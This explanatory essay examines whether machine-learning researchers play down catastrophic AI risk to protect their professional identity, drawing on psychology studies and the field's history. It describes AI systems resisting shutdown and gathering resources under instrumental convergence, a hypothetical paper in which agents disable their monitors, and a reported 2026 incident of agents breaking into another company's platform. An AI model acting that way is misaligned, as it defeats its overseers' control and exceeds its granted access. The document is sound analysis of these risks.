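# Professional identity and defensiveness among machine learning researchers facing claims of AI risk

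## The claim that AI researchers dismiss danger to protect themselves

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computer science in which engineers train a system on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Chatbots, image generators and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) come from it. ML researchers publish on these systems or build them, in universities and companies. Some of them believe that more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. ("Existential risk" usually covers only the last two.) Others think this is very unlikely, and a few of the best known think the idea is silly.

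People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously have often wondered why so many well-informed colleagues do not. One psychological explanation, which is also an accusation, is that machine learning researchers find reasons to dismiss the warnings because believing them would be unpleasant. On this account, if the warnings are right, the field's reputation will suffer and it may lose funding, and researchers who entered it to do good must consider that their work may do terrible harm.

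The claim matters because hardly anyone outside the field can judge the danger unaided. The US Senate heard from Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the Google Brain research team, at a forum on AI that took up "doomsday scenarios". Ng is sceptical of such scenarios. TechSpot's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* describes how he afterwards tried to talk ChatGPT into killing everyone, judged today's models quite safe, and worried that regulators would stifle innovation. European officials have relied on researchers with the opposite view. According to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a speech to the EU parliament echoed a warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists most alarmed about AI, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice.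 Bengio has told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI researchers disagree about which future to expect (openparliament.ca).

A committee that hears this claim has to consider the witnesses' motives when deciding whom to believe. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 ML researchers because they are closest to the technology and do much to steer it. Most named worries other than extinction. Governments that rely on such answers will underestimate the danger if researchers give them to protect themselves, but a false accusation would give officials an excuse to ignore the people who know the systems best.

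### Two arguments for catastrophic risk

A risk argument is a stated chain of reasons for thinking that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Two such arguments come up often when researchers discuss the subject, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained both plainly in 2019. Neither depends on a machine being conscious or hating anyone.

One argument that AI is dangerous starts from the difficulty of specifying what you want. Engineers give a system an objective that leaves something out, and the system pursues that objective at the expense of whatever they omitted. Researchers call this misalignment. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell gives the everyday example of a social-media feed. A company sets its software to get as many clicks as possible, and the software learns to get more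 by changing what people want to click on, which nobody at the company asked for. A company can at least rewrite the software behind a feed. Russell fears the same mistake in a system with superhuman abilities acting on a global scale, where people could neither foresee the harm nor prevent it.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio argues that a machine could understand what its makers meant and still not act on it. He is answering the usual reply that a machine that clever would surely understand their intentions. As an example, he points to corporations, which keep finding loopholes in the laws that societies write to say what they want from them.

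The other argument, instrumental convergence, is about the means to a goal. A robot sent across town to deliver a parcel will fail if a passer-by switches it off. If it can plan ahead, it therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. A fuller battery or money for a taxi would also help it make the delivery. The same reasons apply to almost any other goal, so a very capable system might resist shutdown and gather resources whatever its builders had asked of it. Yann LeCun, for many years head of AI research at Facebook, has objected that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless people build one in. Russell answers that the drive arises anyway, as a step towards whatever goal people did build in.

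Both arguments are conditional. They describe what a sufficiently capable system might do, and leave open whether anyone will build such a system soon, or whether people could stop it. Bengio has broken the question into four statements to which a person can attach probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal.
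- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and either B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The rough probability of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The bracket in the middle is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming for simplicity that they are independent. If two researchers both put A at 50%, B at 20% and C at 30%, the middle bracket is 44% for each of them. If one has 90% confidence in existing defences and the other has 40%, their totals are about 2% and 13%. One sounds relaxed and the other alarmed, although they agree about the machines and differ only in their confidence in existing defences.

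A researcher's low estimate of AI risk can come from a considered view about defences or from a wish that the defences were good. The estimate could be the same in either case, which is a reason for caution about inferring motives from it.

### Who has made the claim

Russell's 2019 article, adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, is an early and blunt version of this claim. He complained that researchers had put their effort into "various forms of denial" when they should have been thinking hard about the danger, and he listed a number of objections that he found feeble. He seems to have been most surprised by the claim, in a report on the future of the field from an organisation called AI100, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. After decades of trying to build machines as intelligent as people, some AI researchers were now saying that it could not be done, and Russell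 wrote that they offered no evidence. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to unite against anything that sounds like an attack on AI.

Russell used the word "suspect," and his evidence supports little more than a suspicion. He inferred a motive from the poor quality of an argument, but clever people also argue poorly about subjects they have barely thought about. In 2019, many ML researchers had perhaps given AI risk little thought.

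David Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, came closer to that explanation four years later. Before he entered the field, he had assumed that its members had good reasons for their calm. After ten years among them, he attributed it mainly to "cultural and historical" causes in *Facing ai extinction*. He wrote that earlier disappointments had taught researchers not to ask what would happen if they succeeded, and that they dismissed outsiders' worries as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. Only part of this is about self-protection, since researchers who have never heard an argument need no motive for failing to accept it. Krueger also takes a side in the debate. He helped to set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, and in an interview with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he called human extinction "more likely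 than not" unless governments change course.

Unlike Russell, who had guessed at other people's motives, Bengio described his own. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and in 2023 he became one of the most prominent people warning about it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published that August, he admitted to having spent years "looking the other way" and connected this with the wish to see oneself as good. His account is still one man's memory of his motives, written after he had changed his mind. He also wrote that people on both sides, himself included, should look at the emotions behind their certainty.

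Russell blames loyalty to the group, Bengio blames researchers' self-image, and much of what Krueger describes is a habit the field picked up from its past. These claims can all be true at once, but supporting them requires different evidence.

### What the claim commits its supporters to

The version of the claim most worth testing combines Russell's explanation, group loyalty, with Bengio's, self-image. Professional identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from their occupation and its purpose. An identity threat is information implying that a group the person belongs to, or their own role in it, is harmful, incompetent or worthless. The defensiveness hypothesis is that identity threat makes ML researchers judge catastrophic risk to be lower than their evidence warrants.

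The hypothesis concerns whether researchers fairly weigh the evidence they have, which can be judged without knowing the true size of the risk. It could therefore be correct even if AI is perfectly safe. The danger could also be enormous and every sceptic honestly mistaken. Showing that someone has a motive to dismiss a risk does not show that they are wrong about it. A brewer has an obvious motive to doubt a study linking beer to cancer, but the study may still be unsound.

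The psychological hypothesis is about people who sincerely believe what they say. Bengio, for example, says that he believed the reassuring arguments at the time, and there is no reason to doubt him. Someone who privately expected disaster but denied it in public to protect a grant or a share price would be a different and simpler case.

The claim describes a tendency that need not affect all ML researchers equally. Bengio, Krueger and Russell all belong to the profession they are describing. The tendency can lower some researchers' estimates of the danger a lot and others' hardly at all, and it can affect people who still end up worried.

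Researchers may dismiss the danger for three reasons other than defensiveness. They may not know the arguments, as Krueger says of many he has met. They may know the arguments but want experimental proof, as is usual in ML, which the arguments cannot supply. Krueger concedes that no safe experiment could settle whether a system would kill everyone. Or they may have found a premise that is false. Researchers who don't know the arguments should respond to a good explanation, and those who want experimental proof should change their minds when somebody produces it. Those with a sound objection should be able to say which step is wrong and why. Defensive researchers should resist the same evidence more when it reflects badly on their own work than when it does not, which is much harder to observe from outside.

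### The dispute in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the field as a whole was not dismissing the danger. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these employees had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary. The same month, agents built by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the platform of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and senior people backed him. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within ten years was not unreasonable (董, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), saw a "meaningful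 risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

Some leading researchers remained sceptical. LeCun, by then running his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He gave broader reasons in Seoul a few days later, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly replays knowledge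 that people already have, and that it improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that he found no step of Hinton's argument credible. In Jordan's retelling, Hinton argues that we understand the brain, can reproduce it in silicon, can copy it at will, and can pool what the copies learn until superintelligence results.

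Many people held views somewhere in between. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected extinction by 2030 as fantasy but insisted that AI was already doing harm and carried many real risks. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argued that researchers do not yet have even clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems began to design their own successors.

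The views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on AI risk are hard to explain by professional identity alone. The three shared the Turing Award for the same line of work and built their careers on it, so the idea that this work may be dangerous should threaten each of them. Hinton and Bengio now say that it is dangerous, but LeCun does not. Something besides the threat must explain the difference, and it could be LeCun's temperament, his company, or simply his opinion of what current systems can do.

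LeCun questions the motives of people who disagree with him. He told Forlini that many of those working on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Jordan thinks that the young researchers who resign with a warning enjoy feeling virtuous and being seen as important.

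## How a threat to professional identity could change a researcher's judgment

LeCun's remark about agendas, Jordan's about feeling virtuous, and Russell's about tribalism are all guesses at other people's motives. Such guesses are easy to make and hard to refute. The defensiveness hypothesis is easier to test if it is split into four premises, because evidence for one may not support the others.

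1. Claims of catastrophic risk threaten an identity that ML researchers value.
2. People who feel such a threat hold unwelcome claims to a stricter standard than welcome ones.
3. The stricter standard changes what ML researchers believe, and not only what they say.
4. The effect is large enough to explain a material part of their dismissal of the risk.

Warnings about AI do not obviously threaten the people who build it. The claim that their software may end civilisation is partly a compliment, since it credits them with the most powerful technology in history. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, passes on a suggestion that superintelligent machines could hurt people's sense of self-worth by outperforming them, but that would hurt surgeons and novelists as much as ML researchers. If ML researchers have a special reason to be defensive, it must be the charge that their work does harm.

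The size of the effect also matters. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% but would have put it at 3% without the threat to their professional identity. The threat changed their judgment, but it explains almost none of the difference between their estimate and a colleague's estimate of 40%.

### One researcher, one paper

A hypothetical researcher has spent eight years teaching AI agents to plan further ahead. She reads a paper reporting that agents trained with her method sometimes disable the software that monitors them. The paper concludes that more capable versions could escape human control. She is unconvinced, and psychologists have several explanations for how she may have reached that judgment.

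Social identity threat is an identity threat aimed at the group as a whole. A researcher who reads in a paper that people like her are reckless might read the rest looking for mistakes, even if the paper is about somebody else's method, because the insult is to her field. It may not help if the critic is a former labmate. People usually take criticism better from insiders, but Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, found in three experiments that this advantage disappears when people feel that their group is under threat, and they start to suspect the insider's motives.

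In identity-protective reasoning, a person judges facts in the way that fits their group's values. This can happen even if the researcher doesn't feel insulted. Perhaps everyone whose respect she wants thinks only cranks talk about runaway machines, and would see her as a crank if she agreed with the paper. If her colleagues were worried about AI instead, the same reasoning would make her more worried than the evidence warrants.

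Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that conflict. For an ML researcher reading a paper about AI risk, the thoughts might be "I do good" and "my work could help to kill people". She could feel this discomfort even if she had never met another ML researcher. She can relieve it by changing her work or, much more quickly, by deciding that the paper is wrong.

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people stop applying their moral standards to something they are doing. The researcher might accept all the paper's claims but tell herself that another group would publish the same method within months. She keeps working without changing her estimate of the danger. Moral disengagement therefore supports the defensiveness hypothesis only when it involves playing down the harm.

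The paper may also call for limits on her kind of research, and people resist messages that threaten their freedom to do something they value. Psychologists call this reactance. To an outsider, all these reactions look alike, and they also look like the reaction of a researcher who has noticed that the experiment was badly done.

### What gamers do with unwelcome research

Psychologists have studied video game players to test whether people judge evidence more strictly when it threatens their identity. Research linking violent games to aggression suggests something shameful about players. Some players care far more than others about being gamers, so psychologists can check whether those who care most object most to the research.

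Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, recruited 655 gamers through a university mailing list. Each gamer read summaries of two studies, one concluding that violent games make people aggressive and the other that they do not. The experimenters varied the order of the summaries and swapped the methods between them, so that neither conclusion always came with the better-looking experiment. The gamers then rated each study on nine statements, such as that it was a waste of public money.

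The more strongly people identified as gamers, the more harshly they rated the study that found harm (a correlation of 0.29). Their ratings of the reassuring study hardly depended on identification (−0.04). Strong identifiers also wrote more criticism of the threatening study's methods, although that correlation was only 0.16. They did not write noticeably more about other matters, such as the competence of its authors, so defensive criticism can look very much like careful peer review.

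On these figures, a gamer one standard deviation above average in identification would rate the threatening study about 0.3 points more harshly than an average gamer, on a six-point scale. A difference that small might sway an undecided reader, but it would hardly make a convinced reader dismiss the study.

Keen gamers may already have believed that games are harmless. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found in experiments on affirmative action and gun control that people argue against whatever contradicts their opinions and accept supporting arguments without examining them. This can happen even when nobody attacks their profession or hobby. It is also reasonable to scrutinize a surprising claim somewhat more than an expected one. In an earlier set of studies, *Gamers against science* (2014), Nauroth's group tried to separate the effect of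 identity from that of prior belief. How strongly gamers identified as gamers explained their ratings better than their beliefs about violent games or their playing habits did.

If a threat causes the resistance, relieving the threat should reduce the resistance even though the evidence stays the same. In another experiment by Nauroth and colleagues, 459 gamers took an easy word test and read the threatening study. Some then learned that gamers as a group had scored above average, some learned that they personally had, and the rest got no feedback. Among those who got no feedback, each extra point of identification with gamers raised the odds of posting a purely negative public comment by about 70%. Praise for gamers as a group removed that link but did not measurably change how they rated the study. Anyone who studies ML researchers through their public remarks could therefore mistake a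 show of loyalty to the group for a belief.

Other psychologists have eased the threat before showing people the evidence, using an exercise called self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something else they value about themselves. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) gave committed supporters and opponents of the death penalty a scientific report that contradicted their views on whether it deters crime. Self-affirmation made them less biased in judging the report. The forum post *Review of studies says you can decrease motivated cognition through self-affirmation* includes extracts describing a similar result for abortion. Partisans who had written about a personal value, such as their friendships, were less one-sided about a debate between two activists, though everyone was still more confident afterward than before.

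Several teams later tried different versions of the exercise on political attitudes, factual beliefs and conspiracy theories, and consistently found little effect. Either the exercise does not reliably relieve the threat, or the threat was not causing much of the resistance.

### Whether the threat changes beliefs

Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, tried to measure beliefs indirectly. They ran two experiments with 788 people each. Participants estimated how aggressive an imaginary player would be after a gaming session, in six scenarios that varied the violence of the game and the hours played. The psychologists used these estimates to infer how strongly each person believed that violent games cause aggression. The participants then read research that found either harm or no harm, and answered again.

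In the first experiment, among people who read that games do harm, those who never played the relevant kinds of game had an estimated 22% chance of moving away from that conclusion, compared with 81% for the heaviest players. The second experiment used invented research reports with identical methods and different results, so that players could not be reacting to a difference in quality. The estimated chance of moving away was 41% for those who never played and 76% for the heaviest players.

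This is better evidence about belief than a count of angry comments, but the measure was noisy. A person's score before reading barely predicted their score afterwards (a correlation of 0.11). Seetahul and Greitemeyer also did not measure whether heavy players felt threatened, and they concede that someone who has played for years without becoming violent may have a legitimate reason for doubt.

The effects of professional identity are harder to separate from those of experience in ML researchers. An engineer who has spent 20 years watching AI systems fail at simple things has both a professional identity to protect and extensive first-hand experience. A finding that such people are unusually sceptical of risk arguments cannot show which of the two is responsible.

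### Whether experts behave like gamers

Scientific training might not protect against these effects. *The Quality of Evidence Revealing Subtle Gender Biases in Science* (Handley, Brown and colleagues, 2015) came close to testing this directly, by having scientists judge research critical of their own profession. The study gave 205 university faculty a genuine abstract reporting bias against women in science. Men rated the research less favourably than women did, and the difference was especially large among faculty in science and engineering. Handley suggested in The Conversation that a male scientist might read such results and foresee fewer opportunities for men, which would be a worry about jobs as much as about identity.

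The result may not be reliable. Shanks, Coles and Yeo (2024), in *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence*, recruited 1,171 members of the public for three further experiments with the same abstract. The gap between men and women was about 1% of the rating scale, compared with about 6% in the original work. Pooling 11 experiments, they estimated a small difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. They did not retest faculty, but they thought the original faculty result might be a false positive.

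Shanks and colleagues also point out that a gap between two groups does not show which of them is biased. Men may have been too hard on the research, or women too easy on it. The same goes for any gap between ML researchers and people who study AI safety.

*“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) gives more reason to trust professionals. Kahan and colleagues gave 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public legal problems designed to provoke political bias. The public split according to their cultural values, and the students split only modestly less. Judges and lawyers largely agreed, whatever their values. Yet the same judges were divided over climate change and marijuana, much as the public was. Kahan and colleagues concluded that professional judgment resists identity-protective reasoning within the expert's own domain but gives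 no special protection outside it.

An ML researcher can usually tell whether an experiment on a neural network is sound, but nobody has professional experience of societies losing control of machines more capable than themselves. Yampolskiy compares an AI researcher who gives opinions on AI safety to a cement expert who is asked where to put a building's emergency exits. Another difference is that the legal problems, which concerned littering and the disclosure of information, involved no accusation against the judges, while an ML researcher reading a risk paper is closer to being accused.

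Experts can also be biased within their own domain. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which psychologists paid 108 forensic experts to score the same offenders for risk, using standard instruments. The psychologists misled some experts into thinking that the prosecution had hired them and others into thinking that the defence had. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers attributed the effect to only some of the experts. Money, loyalty to a client or selective attention could explain it without professional identity playing any part.

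Expertise seems to reduce bias in some settings but not eliminate it. None of these experiments provides a usable estimate of how much bias would remain in an ML researcher reading about the risk of extinction from AI.

### The rival explanations

Besides defensiveness, a researcher's scepticism about AI risk could come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, a demand for experiments, correct judgment, past false alarms or money. Researchers who know only a weak version of the arguments count as unfamiliar with them. Yampolskiy thinks that some sceptics have met only such versions, or have found a flaw in one route to disaster and stopped there.

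Wanting experiments is a habit of the discipline. Another habit that can look defensive is common to scientists in general, including those in fields such as soil chemistry. They learn to answer referees' criticism while changing their papers as little as possible.

A researcher who has seen many confident predictions about thinking machines fail has another reason to discount the next one. Yampolskiy quotes the conclusions of a 2009 panel convened by AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers. The panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", including the idea that computers might soon design ever more intelligent computers. Its members may have been protecting their field or remembering earlier predictions that had failed.

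Financial motives are easy to confuse with professional identity. Yampolskiy lists career, funding, reputation and stock options together as reasons why AI developers cannot judge their products impartially. He also mentions that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared its effect on the field's development and funding. One way to separate the two motives is to look at retired professors, who no longer need grants but may still be proud of their work.

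The explanations predict different things about who worries, how people respond to the arguments, and whether they examine speculative benefits of AI as closely as speculative risks.

| Explanation | Who worries most | What hearing the arguments does | Speculative benefits compared with speculative risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensiveness | Researchers whose self-image depends least on the field, or whose own speciality the argument spares | Little, or it hardens opposition, unless something also relieves the threat | Benefits get an easier ride, most of all from people who identify strongly with the field |
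| Unfamiliarity | People who have read the arguments, whatever they work on | It raises estimates, including those of proud researchers | Equal scrutiny once people know both cases equally well |
| Demand for experiments | People from branches that accept theoretical argument | Little, but a good experiment changes minds | Equal doubt about benefits that nobody has demonstrated |
| Past false alarms | Newcomers who did not live through the failed predictions | Little, until some of the predictions come true | Equal doubt, since AI's promoters have also been wrong |
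| Money | People whose income does not depend on rapid progress | Little while the income is at stake, more afterwards | Benefits that attract funding get an easier ride, and so do risks that attract it |
| Correct judgment | People who misunderstand the systems or the arguments | Little, and the sceptics can name the faulty step | Equal scrutiny where the evidence is equally good |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person, and some of their predictions overlap. If veterans worry less than newcomers, the reason could be that they have seen past false alarms, but it could also be defensiveness, because they have put more of their lives into the field. If researchers hear the arguments explained well and none of them change their minds, every explanation except unfamiliarity remains possible.

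It is more useful to compare how a researcher treats speculative risks and speculative benefits. Suppose a researcher happily repeats that AI will cure most cancers by 2040 but demands experimental proof before discussing whether AI might escape control by then. A general demand for experiments does not explain the difference. But the comparison is fair only if the two claims have similar support. AI has already helped doctors detect disease and has never caused an extinction, so some difference in treatment is reasonable. Even a clear double standard could be due to money rather than a threat to professional identity.

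### Flipping the sign

Many people distrust this kind of psychological explanation altogether because it is easy to reverse. If someone says that ML researchers play down the danger to protect their status and profits, someone else can say that safety researchers exaggerate it to protect theirs. The same argument can also be made about nuclear war or climate change. If an explanation would fit whatever people believed, it can't show why they believe it.

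This objection is a good one, and it applies to much of what people write about AI sceptics. Yampolskiy calls the AI developers' conflict of interest "unquestionable", but a career in AI safety also depends on other people thinking that AI is dangerous. After two experiments on defensive gamers, Seetahul and Greitemeyer remark that researchers in their own field, violent games, may also be a defensive group, since they still disagree after decades of work.

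To answer the objection, an experimenter has to measure the motive separately from the belief, and include a case in which the motive should push the other way. Let H be how harshly a person rates a study. The quantity to look for is

[H(threatening, strong) − H(reassuring, strong)] − [H(threatening, weak) − H(reassuring, weak)],

where "strong" and "weak" describe how much the raters identify with their group. Comparing each person's ratings of the two studies allows for people who are harsh about everything. Comparing strong with weak identifiers allows for the possibility that one study really is worse.

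For example, the results of the gamer experiment by Nauroth and colleagues imply that people who identified strongly as gamers (one standard deviation above average) rated the threatening study about 0.6 points more harshly than the reassuring one on a six-point scale. Those who identified weakly (one standard deviation below average) rated the threatening study about 0.1 points more gently. The difference between these two effects is about 0.7 points, and it would have been close to zero if gamers' identity had not affected their judgment.

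An experimenter could do the same with ML researchers, using one paper in which an agent evades its monitors and another, with identical methods, in which it does not. The experimenter should also have AI safety researchers rate both papers. If their professional identity biases them in the opposite direction, the most committed of them should find more fault with the reassuring paper, and the total should be negative. The experiment could find bias in both groups or in neither.

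This would not fully control for prior beliefs, because people who identify strongly with a field may also have learned more about it. A better experiment would randomly choose researchers to receive praise for their field, then ask for their private estimates of the danger. The praise contains no information about whether AI is safe, so if it made them more worried, none of the five rival explanations would account for the change.

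## The field's reputation, its funding and its critics from outside

The defensiveness hypothesis assumes that ML researchers have something to protect, and their field's reputation is an obvious candidate. Earlier generations of AI researchers damaged that reputation, and lost a good deal of government funding, by promising machines that could do whatever people do.

### Promises and AI winters

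In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and explains why AI researchers made so many such predictions. Their work needed expensive computers and had few commercial uses, so they depended on a few sponsors, above all ARPA, the US military's research agency, and had to keep persuading them that great things were about to happen.

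AI researchers have heard unflattering guesses about their motives since at least the early 1970s, when Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess their work. He spent two months on the assessment. In the survey that opens *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but saw little value in the robot-building that researchers hoped would link the two. He wrote that failed predictions had embarrassed people in the field, and that respected scientists were still sending him letters about machines that would surpass human intelligence by 2000. He also passed on a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to give birth, and remarked that robots might be the ideal compensation.

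Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). Haigh writes that the council that commissioned Lighthill's report wanted a justification for withdrawing funds from one Edinburgh laboratory, and Bushell writes that Lighthill was given strong guidance about what to find. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who himself worked at Edinburgh, sided with Lighthill. He regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, coined the term "cognitive science" for such work, and preferred to call himself a cognitive scientist.

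Haigh thinks there was no "AI winter", or collapse in funding and interest, in the years after Lighthill's report, though people often describe those years as the first one. Membership of a leading American group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. The cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, but researchers remember the period as a disaster because the people who gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs came from those laboratories.

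An AI winter did begin in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. The US military gave up on its self-driving vehicle in 1987. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh recalls that Drew McDermott of Yale had described the danger at a conference in 1984. In McDermott's worst case, the money vanishes and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." By 2010, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak.

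Researchers who worked on neural networks had another reason to avoid the name AI. It had come to mean programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and a popular 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Supporters of neural networks called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, among other names. A student who joined them in 2005 would probably have learned to measure progress on particular tasks, such as recognising speech, and to leave the goal of building thinking machines to others.

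Work on narrow tasks made the field respectable again, and it was also the work that succeeded. Lighthill had already noticed that programs succeeded only when their makers put in a great deal of knowledge about one kind of problem. A researcher who declined to talk about human-level machines in 2005 may have been protecting the field's reputation, but she may also have recognized that nobody knew how to build one.

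### How the question came back

Krueger argues that this caution became a blind spot. By 2012, when neural networks began to improve quickly, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and were working on projects like self-driving cars. At the time, Krueger himself did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime.

When people started asking again, many of them came from other fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, two physicists, Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, joined Russell in 2014 in warning that people might be unable to control superintelligent AI. A philosopher talking about superintelligence probably reminded some researchers of the 1980s,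 whose promises they had spent years living down. Krueger thinks researchers dismissed such people as ignorant far too quickly.

Krueger bases this on ten years of conversations, and he did not keep a count. He also has a stake, since he now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that he describes in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) as helping society confront the risks of AI. Some leading researchers had in fact asked his question before 2012. The sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 met to consider whether people could lose control of computers. According to Yampolskiy, its members read the literature and suggested telling the public why scientists felt comfortable and how promising AI was.

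Krueger may still be right about ordinary researchers, even if many of them never felt threatened. Researchers who lost their grants in 1990 could have taught their students not to speculate, and the students could have kept the habit.

### Boundary work

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists describe science to keep rivals out and protect their own authority and resources. Their descriptions vary with the rival. In Gieryn's best-known example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed the practical usefulness of science when arguing against religion, but presented it as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when comparing it with engineering. Boundary work can be honest, as when doctors warn patients about quacks, which usually helps the patients.

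People who call a worry "science fiction" are saying that it belongs to novelists. AI researchers once cared less about keeping their work separate from fiction. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* on HAL, the film's murderous computer.

Calling a critic a Luddite implies that they fear machines because they do not understand them. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, likened the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He said that people are afraid when they do not know what a technology will do to "our sense of self and our livelihood". The defensiveness hypothesis explains researchers' resistance to claims of AI risk in the same way. Russell replies that nuclear engineers who want to control a reactor are not Luddites, and that Alan Turing and Minsky,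 who had also raised concerns, were not ignorant about computers.

"Doomer" is a newer word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. It describes a temperament, so people can apply it even to Hinton and Bengio, who clearly understand neural networks.

Some ML researchers also complain that many prominent safety researchers do not write code. Yampolskiy answers that one can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory. The complaint has some force when the dispute is about what an existing system can do, but much less when it is about whether people could control a system that nobody has built. In any case, much safety research is now ordinary technical work. *Mind the Gap!* gives much of the credit to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned the philosophers' worries into problems that engineers can study, such as systems that find ways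 to score well without doing what people wanted.

People who worry about AI also draw boundaries around who counts as an expert. Yampolskiy complains about psychologists and web developers who give opinions on AI safety, and he considers most AI researchers the wrong kind of expert. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who work on other safety problems and lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures too.

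People also exclude some ideas just to save time. The forum post *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* points out that nobody can investigate every alarming idea, so busy people rely on quick tests, such as whether the idea comes from experts or sounds like science fiction. The case for AI catastrophe fails many such tests, and its supporters can look like flat-earthers at first glance. The post says ML researchers should hear the case out if someone they respect makes it well, but leaves open whether they owe it any attention if they have seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk. One commentator who already knew the arguments still found several of the tests persuasive, including the observation that people who predict technological doom have usually been wrong.

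The labels alone therefore cannot show whether a researcher is being defensive. It would be stronger evidence of defensiveness if she kept using them after a trusted colleague had explained the argument to her.

### The AI100 report of 2016

Russell's main evidence of tribalism is one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from AI100, a long-term Stanford project that grew out of the 2009 AAAI panel. AI100 asked 17 experts in AI, law, economics and other subjects to describe how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. They wrote that, unlike in films, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

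Russell compared this to a group of leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that the panel was defending the field against an attack it expected. He found this an odd defense, because it amounts to a promise that AI will never succeed.

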